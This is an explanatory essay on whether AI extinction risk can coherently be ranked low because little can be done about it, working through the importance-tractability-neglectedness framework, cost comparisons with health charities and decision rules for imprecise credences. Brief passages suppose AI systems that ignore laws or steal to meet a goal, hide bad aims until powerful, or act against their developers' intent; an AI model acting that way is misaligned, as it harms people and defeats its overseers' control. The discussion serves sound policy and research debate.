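# Ranking AI extinction risk low because little can be done about it

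## The importance-tractability-neglectedness framework and the dispute about ranking

Extinction risk from AI is the probability that advanced AI causes the death of all humans. Some authors' estimates also include a permanent loss of human control, which people could survive. Two kinds of work aim to lower the risk. Alignment research is technical work to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend. AI governance is the attempt to shape how people build and use AI, through laws, agreements, standards and company policies.

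In one version of the dispute over how much priority work on AI extinction risk deserves, a skeptic ranks the harms that AI does or might do and puts extinction near the bottom, below harms such as biased hiring software or mass surveillance. A critic infers that the skeptic thinks extinction is very improbable. The skeptic denies this, saying that extinction ranks low because nobody can do anything useful about it today, and that the ranking implies nothing about how likely it is.

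The critic was guessing at the skeptic's credence, or degree of belief in a claim, from 0 to 1. The skeptic answered with a low-tractability verdict, the judgement that extra work on extinction risk would achieve too little to deserve priority. Real skeptics word this reply in several ways, not all of them equivalent. Whether even the simplest version is coherent depends on how a ranking combines probability and tractability. Effective altruists, who try to work out where money and labour do the most good, have a standard tool for this.

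### From a donor's filter to a formula

The importance, tractability and neglectedness (ITN) framework began as a way to save research time. Holden Karnofsky developed it around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, a project of the charity evaluator GiveWell, according to *ITN framework*, an entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's main discussion site. GiveWell (2013) described the method in May of that year. Staff would ask of each cause what the problem is, what interventions are possible and who else is working on it. They would look for causes that attract unusually little philanthropy relative to their importance and tractability. They would spend about twenty hours on many of the causes they considered. GiveWell used no formula and expected the answers to involve judgement calls.

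The formula came from work on a different question, namely how much it is worth to fund research on a problem when nobody knows how hard the problem is. Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, compared spending an extra dollar on research now with keeping it for a year. Let z be the total spent on the problem so far, and B the benefit of having the solution one year sooner. He assumed that the extra dollar raises the chance of a solution this year by k/z, where k is a constant. The dollar is then worth kB/z.

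B is the scale of the problem, 1/z its neglectedness, and the remaining factor k its tractability. Cotton-Barratt had not set out to reproduce GiveWell's three factors, and he took the match as some evidence that they are sound. The evidence is mild because the model assumes that the chance of success falls off as 1/z, which builds in neglectedness from the start. The more useful result was a way to quantify tractability, which had been the vaguest of the three factors.

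80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, built on this work to create its own scoring system, with factors it calls scale, solvability and neglectedness. It used to score solvability qualitatively, but later redefined it as the percentage of the problem that doubling the resources would solve. That figure is perhaps 10 to 100% where progress is easy and 1% where it is slow.

### The three ratios

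In the formal version each factor is a ratio:

- Importance = good done / percentage of the problem solved
- Tractability = percentage of the problem solved / percentage increase in resources
- Neglectedness = percentage increase in resources / extra dollar

Multiplying importance, tractability and neglectedness cancels the middle terms and leaves the good done per extra dollar. This is the marginal value of work on the problem, or the good done by the next unit of money or labour rather than the average unit. Neglectedness equals one divided by current spending. A 1% increase in spending costs 10,000 dollars if the world spends a million dollars a year on a problem, and 10 million if it spends a billion.

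In a 2016 talk, Cotton-Barratt conceded that the factorisation is mathematically trivial and looks like a needless complication, but he defended it because the separate factors are easier to interpret and measure than the whole. Because the factors are multiplied, a very low score on any one of them is enough to rule out a cause. He would not spend an hour helping a bee, however easy and neglected the task, because so little is at stake. He also would not work on a perpetual motion machine, however valuable and neglected, because it almost certainly can't be built.

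Ageing is a more realistic example. It accounts for almost two thirds of global ill health, and only a tiny number of institutes try to prevent its physical causes. Yet many scientists think it is very hard to solve, and 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* treats this as a major reason against working on it now, though one that its other advantages could outweigh. The skeptic's reply therefore has a reasonable form, since a problem can be enormous and neglected and still rank low because effort does so little to solve it.

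Cotton-Barratt points out that "high priority" can mean either that the world should spend a lot on a problem in total or that extra spending on it would do a lot of good now. The two differ when a problem already gets plenty of money, as in his example of climate change. A skeptic who calls extinction risk a low priority might be making either claim. The product of the three ratios bears only on the claim about extra spending, because it ranks problems by the value of the next dollar.

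### Where the probability goes

Malaria is killing people now, so we can measure its importance by counting deaths and illness. Extinction from AI may never happen, so work on it can only reduce its probability, and "solving the whole problem" means reducing that probability to zero. The value of doing so is the probability of extinction multiplied by how bad extinction would be, so importance already includes the probability.

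Tractability, in the formal sense, does not. It is the share of the risk that a given proportional increase in resources would remove, whatever the size of the risk. Two terms from medical statistics help to keep this straight. Relative risk reduction is the fraction of the existing risk that an intervention removes. Absolute risk reduction is the number of percentage points by which the risk falls. If a programme takes extinction risk from 10% to 9%, the relative reduction is a tenth and the absolute reduction is one point. Write p for the probability of extinction, L for the loss if it happens, t for the share of the risk that a doubling of resources removes, and W for current spending. For a small increase in spending, to a rough approximation:

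good done per extra dollar = (p × L) × t × (1/W)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the world spends 200 million dollars on reducing extinction risk and that L is 8 billion deaths. Ann, Ben and Chloe agree on both figures but disagree about the rest.

| | Credence in extinction | Share of the risk that a doubling removes | Absolute risk reduction | Cost per expected death averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
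| Ann | 10% | 1% | 0.1 points | 25 dollars |
| Ben | 0.1% | 1% | 0.001 points | 2,500 dollars |
| Chloe | 10% | 0.01% | 0.001 points | 2,500 dollars |

For Ann, a 10% chance of 8 billion deaths means 800 million expected deaths (an average weighted by probability). Doubling spending would cost 200 million dollars and remove 1% of them, or 8 million. Ben thinks the danger is a hundred times less likely than Ann does. Chloe agrees with Ann about the likelihood but thinks the work is a hundred times less effective. Anyone who also values future generations will multiply L by some large number, which lowers the cost in every row by the same factor and doesn't change their order.

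Ben and Chloe will put extinction risk in the same place on any list, so a critic who sees only the list cannot tell which of them wrote it. The critic therefore cannot infer from a low rank alone that whoever wrote it thinks extinction is improbable. The skeptic claims to hold Chloe's position, which is consistent.

The scoring system that 80,000 Hours uses gives the same result. Two points on any factor represent a tenfold difference. A problem whose solution would cut the risk of extinction by 10% scores 16 for scale, and one whose solution would cut it by 0.1% scores 12. On solvability, a problem scores 4 if doubling the resources would solve 1% of it, and 0 if doubling them would solve 0.01%. Ann's scores add up to 20. Ben's and Chloe's each add up to 16, because Ben loses four points on scale and Chloe loses four on solvability. 80,000 Hours treats a four-point gap between problems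 as grounds for reasonable confidence about which is better to work on, so this is a big loss by its own standard. To lose that many points, Chloe also has to use the lowest row of the solvability table.

This method works only if tractability is relative, meaning the share of the risk that the work would remove. Suppose a skeptic argues that no research programme would lower extinction risk by more than a thousandth of a percentage point. Ben and Chloe would both agree, even though Ben thinks the work perfectly tractable, because the absolute reduction also depends on how likely extinction is. We could instead define importance as how bad extinction would be if it happened and tractability as the percentage points of risk removed, and the product would be the same. But a low tractability score may then simply reflect a low probability, so giving tractability as the reason no longer rules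 out what the critic suspected.

MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022) make this point more generally in a footnote to *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*. They note that progress on a problem can be measured in absolute or relative terms, and that the definitions of importance and tractability have to change to match. Someone who combines the relative definition of importance with the absolute definition of tractability counts the improbability of extinction twice.

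Tractability does include the probability that the work succeeds. 80,000 Hours scores it by expected value, so a 10% chance of solving all of a problem counts the same as a certainty of solving a tenth of it. Someone who thinks alignment research will probably achieve nothing could still give it a one-in-ten chance of solving the problem completely, which would be a high score on this scale.

The problem also has to be defined consistently. *ITN 201*, a guide to these rough estimates, warns against using a broad version of a problem to judge its importance and a narrow one to add up what people already spend on it. An advocate would inflate the estimate by counting every catastrophe AI might cause but only the budgets of a few groups that study extinction. The guide also warns of "illusions of tractability", where an estimate hides unwarranted optimism about how much of the problem anyone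 can realistically affect. It advises defining the problem to include only things that people today can predictably influence, or that the approach in question has leverage over. A skeptic could fairly say that they rank AI extinction risk low because so little of it fits that definition.

### What people mean by "tractable"

In ordinary speech a problem is tractable when we know how to deal with it. The founders of the framework still use the word roughly this way. Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic organisation that grew out of GiveWell Labs, asks in *Strategic Cause Selection* (2025) whether funding can contribute to significant progress, and prefers causes where there are clear ways for extra resources to produce results.

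A problem can do badly on this test and well on the formal one. Before there was a malaria vaccine, nobody knew how to make one, but doubling the research effort might still have given a decent chance of finding one. Similarly, the claim that nobody knows how to align a superhuman AI system is evidence about t, but it doesn't by itself show that t is low. How strong the evidence is depends on what the next stage of research might find.

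Coefficient Giving now gives tractability somewhat less weight than it did in its early years, because it has found tractability hard to judge over the medium term. It reports that what looks hopeless in a programme's second year may look feasible by the fifth. Its example is its early support for the movement to allow more housebuilding in American cities, which went on to win major legislation in New York and California. The example shows that a judgement of intractability can be wrong, but a single success chosen afterwards by its funder can't show how often that happens.

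Tractability can also mean how much work a full solution would take. MacAskill and colleagues offer this as an alternative to Cotton-Barratt's definition, because his gives odd results when returns don't diminish. Suppose a problem needs 1,000 researcher-years and each year contributes equally. Doubling the work from 10 researcher-years to 20 solves 1% of the problem, while doubling it from 100 to 200 solves 10%. Its formal tractability has risen tenfold, though the problem is as hard as before. The marginal value of work is unchanged because neglectedness has fallen tenfold. Cotton-Barratt's measure works most naturally when returns are logarithmic, so that each doubling of effort achieves about the same amount.

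In the alternative scheme, tractability is the whole solution divided by the total work it needs, which in this example is 0.1% per researcher-year. A separate factor, leverage, is the ratio of what the next unit of work achieves to what the average unit achieves. If the next researcher-year would solve 2% of the problem, leverage is 20. A skeptic's claim that making advanced AI safe would take generations of work is about the total work needed, so it implies lower tractability but does not determine leverage. The value of the next dollar depends on both.

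In a 2019 essay, John Halstead objects that informal versions of the framework define tractability loosely. Some define it as cost-effectiveness itself. Others define it as how easy it is to make progress, which seems to mean how much of the problem a given sum would solve. He argues that either definition makes neglectedness redundant, because anyone who knew a problem's importance and its tractability in that sense could already calculate the value of the next dollar spent on it.

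He also objects to the formal version. Someone who knows all three ratios already knows the marginal cost-effectiveness, so it is unclear why they should go through the ratios to reach it. For high-stakes decisions, he would prefer a direct argument about what extra work would achieve. He is right about the algebra, but in practice people may find it easier to guess what doubling spending would do, look up current spending, and check each figure separately than to guess how a thousand dollars would affect the fate of humanity.

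The looseness he describes matters a good deal for the skeptic's reply. If "tractable" just means cost-effective, tractability includes importance, which includes the probability of extinction. A skeptic who used the word that way would be saying that extinction risk ranks low because work on it does little good per dollar, which is what ranking low means, and Ben could say that as truthfully as Chloe. The reply answers the critic only if the skeptic means that extra work would remove a very small share of the risk, whatever the size of the risk.

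## What skeptics mean when they say little can be done

When skeptics say that little can be done about extinction risk from AI, they usually mean that it is too early to work on the problem, that no one has a plan, that nobody would adopt or enforce a solution, that efforts may backfire, or that no one could recognise progress. Different evidence would refute each of these claims, and some don't imply that the risk is hard to reduce.

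### Too early

Skeptics who say it is too early to work on the risk mean that a dollar spent on it now will reduce it less than the same dollar saved, invested and spent later.

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, made this case in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, a 2022 post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He argued that people have usually learned to control a technology by seeing in detail how it does concrete tasks, which nobody can yet do for advanced AI. He also argued that money invested now will pay for much more analysis later.

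The argument for investing money now and spending it on research later gets stronger the further away the danger is. At a 5% real return, a fund grows about 1.3 times in five years, 11 times in fifty and 130 times in a hundred. If the danger is a century away, research today has to be 130 times as useful per dollar as later research to be worth doing now. Bergal (2019), in *Robin Hanson on the futurist focus on AI*, reported that Hanson thought human-level AI was at least a century away, when AI researchers were saying about fifty years, and suspected that this difference explained much of his disagreement with people who worried about the risk.

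In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, the 2019 interview that Bergal was introducing, Hanson said that an unusually early chance to influence events could outweigh the case for saving, but he doubted that AI offered one. According to AI Impacts' summary, he expected to see concrete signs of trouble before it was too late. In his 2022 post, whether to make an exception depends on whether AI advances in big jumps. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about extinction risk from AI, had described a single system suddenly overtaking all others, which would leave no time to spend the savings. Hanson thinks such a jump would not fit the history of innovation. He expects many suppliers whose systems improve gradually, so a taxi firm would notice and replace a scheduling AI that stopped sending cars to passengers.

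Hanson's argument is partly that AI isn't very dangerous. If owners and competitors can keep each system in check, the risk is small whatever research anyone does. So he is a poor example of someone who thinks the danger is serious but can't be reduced.

Jeff Kaufman, a software engineer who spent most of July 2017 looking into the risk and interviewing researchers, came to a milder version of this view. He concluded in his *Superintelligence Risk Project* (2017) that technical work would be moderately more efficient later, but that building up a field of researchers was already useful. He was not convinced either way about whether the risk deserved high priority. Early in the project, in a *Superintelligence Risk Project Update* (2017), he guessed that most machine-learning researchers thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most kinds of thinking,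 was too far away for anyone to make progress on its risks. He then tested the idea that distance to AGI was the main disagreement between these researchers and those who thought they could do useful work, and reported in *Superintelligence Risk Project Update II* (2017) that he had been wrong. Shorter timelines alone may therefore not settle the dispute.

Evidence that early work made later work possible would count against waiting, and the record of alignment research might supply it. So would evidence that the danger would come with too little warning for anyone to spend what they had saved. A skeptic who accepts Hanson's argument has to save the money, and needs a further reason to give it to another cause instead.

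### No plan of attack

Skeptics who say little can be done mean that nobody can name a step and give good reason to expect it to lower the risk. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten, the blog of the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, compares us to a Stone Age man who worries about the safety of high-rise buildings. He might be right to worry, but he can't do anything about it, because the knowledge he needs includes the chemistry of iron ores, which seems to him to have nothing to do with tall buildings.

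The commenter's position is close to the pure tractability defence because it allows that the risk may be real. But its only support is an analogy, which assumes that AI researchers are as far from solving their problem as stone age people were from making steel. That assumption would look wrong if someone proposed a line of research, explained how it would lower the risk, and then got the early results expected from that explanation. Research might also help before anyone has a plan, as with the malaria vaccine.

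A reply in the same discussion points out that not building AI is a known solution, and that the tricky part is enforcing it. The skeptic should therefore say that nobody has a plan for building advanced AI safely. To dismiss the option of not building AI, they also need an argument about whether it can be enforced.

### Nobody would adopt or enforce a solution

Some skeptics who say little can be done accept that a measure might work if the companies or governments in charge of AI adopted it, but predict that they won't.

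*Fear of centralized power vs. fear of misaligned AGI*, an essay by someone who takes the danger seriously, puts the argument about companies bluntly. The writer now believes that even if researchers learned how to give an AI good values of its own, "no one would implement that solution". The writer's reason is that people who run AI projects like power, and those who don't like it enough soon lose it to someone who does.

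The economist Tyler Cowen predicts that states won't cooperate on AI. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, Cowen (2023) wrote that he saw no available options for international cooperation, since governments couldn't revive the World Trade Organization, make the United Nations work or stop the war in Ukraine. His March 2026 column in The Free Press ran under a line saying that the government may be tempted to slow AI development but that America's enemies won't. The failures he listed in 2023 are some evidence for his prediction, but he chose them, and a fair count would also include agreements that states kept, such as the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer.

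Cowen supports alignment research and has funded some of it through his grant programme, Emergent Ventures, so he does not think that all work on the risk is useless. His main advice is "radical agnosticism", which treats extinction as one distant possibility among many. That is a view about how likely extinction is, and he was still arguing about likelihood in September 2026. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, reported that Cowen had been challenging people who worry about AI risk to make predictions that investors could use. A critic on the blog For Our Posterity, in *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*, objected that Cowen had also called recent AI progress unpredictable and had been wrong, and insisted that people can solve the problem.

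Evidence against the prediction would be a company that kept to a costly safety measure while its rivals didn't, or rival states that accepted limits and let each other check them. Even if a skeptic is mostly right about adoption, that only reduces the value of a technical solution. And if adoption is the main obstacle, working on it may be the best use of additional money. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed in July 2026 to delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) until 2040. Its researchers think that people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down. Their proposal illustrates how partial adoption could still matter, though it isn't evidence that governments will agree.

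### Efforts may backfire

A measure backfires if it raises the risk that its supporters want to lower. In the notation of the framework, t is then negative.

In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call restrictions on AI development unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk, which usually includes other permanent catastrophes as well as extinction. They explain why in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Nonproliferation, which limits who can build or obtain the most capable AI systems, would leave many applications relying on a few models, so one flaw could expose them all. It would also give only researchers at a few companies the deep access that safety research needs.

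The claim that restrictions raise the risk is an odd reason for doing nothing, because if it is true, skeptics could help lower the risk by working to stop restrictions. The claim also applies only to the measures it is about, so it isn't an argument against others, such as research on detecting deception. A restriction that limited attackers more than defenders, while outside researchers kept their access, would be evidence against the claim.

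### No one could recognise progress

The last claim is that researchers have no way to test whether their work has lowered the risk. Kaufman heard it from Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University. Littman worried that people working on AI risk were making deductions that were consistent with each other but untested in the world. He argued that this probably isn't progress, since we can't tell whether it is.

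The machine-learning researchers Kaufman interviewed associated AI risk with the theoretical work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. MIRI wanted a satisfying account of how an AI system should reason before anyone built an advanced one. Littman's inference is reasonable for work of that kind, because people can't correct mistakes they never find out about. It applies less to experiments on real systems, such as training a system to learn its goals from people, which Kaufman treated as a separate approach.

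To test whether researchers can recognise progress, an experimenter could hide a known flaw in a model and ask researchers who haven't been told about it to find it. Repeated success would show that they can recognise at least one kind of progress. A skeptic could still doubt that the same methods would work on a system cleverer than the people testing it.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor's ranking rests on

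Narayanan and Kapoor look like the skeptic in the original dispute because they rank harms such as entrenched bias, job losses and mass surveillance above catastrophic ones. But they call these systemic harms "far more important" on the condition that AI is normal technology, something like electricity or the internet that spreads over decades and stays under human control. Their reason is that systemic harms come from people and organisations using AI for their own ends. They don't compare what a dollar would achieve against each harm, so their ranking rests much more on a prediction about AI than on tractability.

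They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced system acts against its developer's or user's intent with catastrophic results, by far the most "speculative" risk they discuss. A risk is speculative in their sense if we don't know whether the true risk is zero and could find out through observation or research. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the earth in 2032. Whether it would hit was already determined, and further measurements resolved the question. They say a 10% forecast of nuclear war in the next decade is different because it mostly reflects a future that nobody can yet know.

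Narayanan and Kapoor class misalignment with the asteroid because the arguments for it rest on assumptions that research could check. One is that people would give great power to a system that takes orders too literally. Suppose someone tells a robot to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible, and it ignores traffic laws or tries to steal them. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they trusted it with anything important. Narayanan and Kapoor also consider it an engineering problem to deal with systems that hide bad aims until they are powerful, and note that defenders can examine a system's internals. They are optimistic that the risk is tractable, and put the main defence downstream of the model, in measures like better cybersecurity and hardened infrastructure.

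They describe what they take to be the median outcome and decline to quantify probabilities. Yet their priorities depend heavily on likelihood. In their 2024 essay, they write that an estimate of 10% over a few decades would obviously be high enough to make the issue a top priority for society. They regard all such estimates as too unreliable for policy, but if they thought the work was futile, they would not concede that a high enough estimate would make it a priority. They also deny that governments should do nothing. In their later essay, they recommend resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, and call for early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and more funding for research on AI risks.

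Neither essay contains the pure tractability defence, but a reader could build it from them. The argument would be that restrictions on AI are unenforceable and harmful, and that safeguards inside a model are inherently brittle, because a model asked to write a persuasive email can't tell whether it is for marketing or fraud. Resilience would be worth paying for anyway, because it protects against many other shocks, so there would be hardly anything left to buy with money earmarked for extinction risk. To make this work, the reader has to extend the point about brittle safeguards from misuse to misalignment, where nobody intends harm, and drop Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence that engineers can deal with deception.

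### The reply from the AI Futures Project

Alexander and his colleagues answered the 2025 essay in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. They read the "speculative" label as suggesting that policymakers shouldn't focus on such risks, but they note that Narayanan and Kapoor never explicitly recommend this.

They object first that the distinction is incoherent, because forecasters disagree about nuclear war too. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ranges from 16% to 40%, and two groups of skilled forecasters once differed tenfold on the yearly risk of dying in one. Anyone with perfect foresight would give either nuclear war or AI catastrophe a probability of 0% or 100%, but the rest of us have to argue about base rates and how far to depart from them. They accept that AI catastrophe is harder to forecast, but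 only by degree. They add that the loss of social trust, which Narayanan and Kapoor list among the systemic harms, is also speculative, since nobody is sure whether AI will make trust better or worse.

The objection shows only that the line is blurry between questions that research could soon settle and questions that it couldn't. But if catastrophic misalignment is a question that research could soon settle, that is a reason to fund the research, as Narayanan and Kapoor themselves propose, not a reason to put the risk at the bottom of a list.

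Alexander and his colleagues also argue that even if speculative risks were a coherent category, it would be dangerous to set them aside. In the first days of March 2020, some people expected the new coronavirus to keep spreading exponentially, and others replied that this required unproven assumptions, such as that it would spread as well outside China as inside it. Alexander and his colleagues think policymakers should have acted on their best guess. They anticipate the objection that they chose a scare that came true rather than one that didn't, like the panic about Halley's Comet in 1910. They reply that they ask only for the best available judgement under uncertainty, and that being very unsure about a danger is no reason to act as if we were certain of safety.

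That is good advice about judging probabilities, but it doesn't rebut the argument that AI extinction risk should rank low purely because little can be done about it. In March 2020, governments already knew how to quarantine travellers and close schools. A skeptic who thinks nothing comparable exists for AI can accept all of the advice and still rank the risk low.

They come closer to addressing tractability when they discuss dangers that may be 25 to 200 years away. They concede that distant risks are harder to prevent and that we should discount the benefits of trying, but they deny that we should discount them to zero. They point to problems that earlier generations could have eased, such as antibiotic resistance and unaffordable housing. People could have prescribed fewer antibiotics or built more houses. The examples are therefore evidence against waiting when a useful step is available,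 but only weak evidence against the claim that nobody has a plan.

### High risk, poor technical prospects, top priority

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who make MIRI's public case about the danger, agree with the pessimists that technical solutions are unlikely but still rank the problem first. In early 2024 MIRI announced that it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time and that it would focus on policy and public communication. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, predicts the outcome in its title if superintelligence is built with anything like present methods. A 2026 podcast from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?*, presented Soares as someone who kept warning about the danger after most people moved on. Others reject the forecast itself, as Understanding AI did in its review of the book,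 *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*.

Yudkowsky and Soares think that not building more powerful AI could still work, and they call for an international treaty to halt its development. States would gather advanced chips in places that inspectors could monitor, ban research into more efficient AI methods, and be willing to use force against anyone who broke the ban. A halt would leave alignment unsolved but give people more time to work on it. Yudkowsky has suggested using that time to make humans intelligent enough to solve it.

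Because they think extinction is so likely, even work with a small chance of success would also avert many deaths in expectation. Suppose that extinction is 95% likely and that doubling the effort on a treaty would remove only a thousandth of the risk. That would still avert about 7.6 million expected deaths, nearly as many as in the earlier example of Ann, who thought extinction was about a tenth as likely and the work ten times as effective.

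A skeptic who thinks alignment research will probably fail must therefore also reject a halt before concluding that little can be done. They could argue, as Cowen does, that states wouldn't keep to one, or, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, that central control over AI would make things worse. Yudkowsky and Soares are also pessimistic about alignment, so if they came to believe that no treaty could slow AI down, they would be close to concluding that little can be done, even though their estimate of the danger hadn't changed.

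## What a low ranking commits its holder to believe

The skeptic is right that a low ranking does not show how probable its holder thinks extinction is. Ben doubted the danger and Chloe doubted that work on it would help, yet they ranked it equally low, because the good done by the next dollar depends on the probability of extinction multiplied by the share of that risk the dollar removes. But anyone who ranks extinction risk low still claims that this product is below some number. To find that number, we need to choose what to compare extinction risk with.

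### A worked example

Cheap health programmes in poor countries are a demanding comparison because people have measured their results. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities*, last updated in September 2025, gives average costs of $3,500 to $5,500 per life saved for four programmes, which provide malaria medicine, mosquito nets, vitamin A supplements and cash incentives for childhood vaccination. At $5,000 per life, a billion dollars would save 200,000 lives.

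The Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) projected a world population of 8.2 billion for July 2026. Suppose we count only people now alive. To save 200,000 of them in expectation, a billion dollars spent on extinction risk has to lower it by 200,000 divided by 8.2 billion. That is about 0.0024 percentage points, or one chance in 41,000. The relative reduction this requires depends on how large the risk is to begin with:

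| Credence in extinction | Share of the risk that a billion dollars must remove to match |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.024% |
| 1% | 0.24% |
| 0.1% | 2.4% |
| 0.01% | 24% |

Anyone who ranks extinction risk below the health programmes must think that a billion dollars would remove less of the risk than the share in their row. Someone whose credence is under 0.0024% doesn't need a view about tractability, because even removing the whole risk would save too few people to outrank those programmes.

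The skeptic in the original dispute wants to be free to accept the top row, which requires believing that a billion dollars removes less than one part in 4,000 of the risk. If a researcher costs 250,000 dollars a year, a billion dollars pays for 4,000 years of work. Growiec and Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites an estimate that about 400 people worldwide worked on alignment in 2022, and a field of that size would take a decade to do that much work. The skeptic's belief may be right, but it is much stronger than the belief that the work will probably fail. A project with a 1% chance of removing a tenth of the risk would remove 0.1% of it in expectation, which is four times the skeptic's limit.

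Even Chloe's estimate is too optimistic to justify ranking extinction risk below the health programmes. She thinks doubling the budget would remove 0.01% of the risk, at 2,500 dollars per expected death averted, which is half of what the health programmes spend to save a life. To rank extinction risk below them, she would have to think that doubling the budget would remove less than about 0.005%.

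These numbers are rough. GiveWell (2024) gave a typical range of 3,000 to 5,500 dollars per life saved over the previous several years, so the price has been fairly stable. But a billion dollars is a lot for this kind of charity to absorb. GiveWell directed 427 million dollars to programmes in its 2025 year and expects its grantmaking to approach or exceed a billion in 2026 (*Metrics Report 2025*). If another billion could save lives only at 10,000 dollars each, every figure in the table would halve, and the skeptic would have to be even more pessimistic.

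Two adjustments favour the skeptic. The malaria programmes mostly save children under five, who have more years left than the average person. And if extinction came late in the century, many people now alive would already have died of something else, so the credence in the table should cover only the next few decades. But anyone who gives weight to future generations has to lower the bar, perhaps by a great deal. I count only people now alive so that the arithmetic doesn't require the skeptic to accept a disputed view about unborn people.

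### Agnosticism about the probability

Many skeptics would rather not commit to one row of the table. Suppose one of them says only that the probability is between 0.01% and 10%. For the ranking to hold across that whole range, a billion dollars must remove less than 0.024% of the risk, the strictest figure in the table. The looser limit of 24% is enough only if the probability is 0.01%. To keep the ranking, someone who is agnostic about the probability must therefore be as pessimistic about the work as someone who is sure that the risk is 10%.

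Informed people do disagree this widely. In their 2024 essay on the website AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor describe a forecasting tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates of extinction from AI by 2100 fell between 0.25% and 12%. The median estimate among forecasters with good records on other questions was 0.38%. For the low ranking to hold across the experts' range, a skeptic would need a relative reduction below 0.02%. A skeptic who trusted the median forecaster could allow a reduction of up to about 0.6%.

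Averaging across estimates of the risk helps the skeptic less than it might seem to. If they think 10%, 1% and 0.01% are equally plausible, their overall credence is about 3.7%, because the highest figure dominates the average. To rank the risk low, they must then believe that a billion dollars would remove less than 0.07% of it.

The skeptic can be unsure about both factors and still sure about the ranking by believing that the work is futile in just those cases where extinction is likely. Suppose either the risk is 10% and a billion dollars removes 0.01% of it, or the risk is 0.01% and a billion dollars removes 10% of it. The absolute reduction is 0.001 percentage points in both cases, well below the bar. This position is coherent, but the skeptic now needs a reason to think that the work achieves less when the risk is higher, and can no longer claim to judge tractability independently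 of any view about the size of the risk.

### Ranking with imprecise credences

A philosopher defending the skeptic could object that averaging is a mistake because the skeptic's credence is imprecise, meaning that it is represented by a range of probabilities rather than a single number. Imprecise credences suit cases where the evidence is too thin to favour any one number. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI extinction is such a case, because there are no similar past events from which to calculate a frequency and no theory from which to deduce a probability.

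On this view, the best defence of a low rank is that the risk ranks low at every probability in the range. The skeptic doesn't have to say which probability is right, or even that one of them is. But to get from a range to a ranking, they need a decision rule, and the choice of rule matters a lot.

Suppose the range runs from 0.01% to 10% and a billion dollars would remove 0.1% of the risk. The money would save 820 people in expectation at the bottom of the range and 820,000 at the top, compared with 200,000 for the health programmes.

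The most cautious rule, maximality, rejects an option only if another does better at every probability in the range. It rejects neither option here, because extinction work does better when the risk is above about 2.4% and the health programmes do better when it is below. The skeptic may therefore give to either, and has no grounds for ranking one below the other. To rank extinction work lower under this rule, they again need the relative reduction in risk to be below 0.024%. Using a range means they don't have to name a single probability, but they still need to be just as pessimistic about what the work can achieve.

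Another rule, gamma-maximin, picks the option whose lowest expected value across the range is highest. The usual version of the rule applies to how the whole world turns out, which is worst if the risk is 10%. In that case extinction work saves 820,000 people in expectation and the health programmes save 200,000, so extinction work ranks higher. The skeptic can get the opposite ranking only by applying the rule to the donor's own contribution, where the lowest expected value for extinction work is 820 lives, far fewer than 200,000. A donor may reasonably dislike the thought of having wasted a billion dollars, but the skeptic would be putting that dislike ahead of avoiding the worst outcome for everyone.

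Narayanan and Kapoor propose something like a third rule for governments. They favour policies that are compatible with a range of estimates of the risk and helpful on balance even if the risk is negligible. A project that only prevents extinction fails this test, because it is useless if there is no risk. One of their readers asked in the comments whether policies shouldn't also be helpful if the risk is high. Without that addition, the rule rejects any policy that wouldn't help if the risk were negligible, however much it would help if the risk were high. With it, a government would look for policies that do well across the whole range, and whether these include specialised work on extinction would depend on how much that work adds if the risk is high.

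Imprecise credences are themselves also controversial. The philosopher Adam Elga argued in 2010 that they allow people to turn down a guaranteed gain. Suppose your credence in some claim runs from 10% to 80%. Someone offers you a bet that loses 10 dollars if the claim is true and wins 15 if it is false, and then a second bet that wins 15 if it is true and loses 10 if it is false. Each bet has an expected loss at some credences in your range, so maximality lets you refuse it. Yet taking both guarantees a gain of 5 dollars. Elga concluded that rational credences must be precise. Defenders reply that you should plan for the two bets together, or at least remember the first when you decide on the second. That seems a fair reply for someone who knows both bets are coming, but it is harder to apply to a donor who receives one funding proposal after another.

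Under maximality, the ranking depends entirely on the highest probability in the range, so the skeptic has the more practical problem of deciding where the range ends. If it ends at 10%, the low ranking holds only if a billion dollars removes less than 0.024% of the risk. If it ends at 50%, the limit is 0.005%. But the evidence was too thin for the skeptic to choose one probability, which also makes it hard to choose an endpoint. Including every probability up to certainty would avoid that choice, but the relative reduction would then have to be below 0.0024%. A skeptic who also has a wide range for the relative reduction must show that the highest reduction multiplied by the highest probability falls below the bar, unless they can show that the two don't occur together. Greater uncertainty therefore makes rankings harder to defend, including this low one.

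### The harms ranked higher

Skeptics who rank AI extinction risk low usually put other AI problems above it, such as biased hiring software or mass surveillance, rather than problems outside AI like malaria. If they rank it low because little can be done about it, they must believe that extra work on bias and surveillance would achieve more than extra work on extinction risk.

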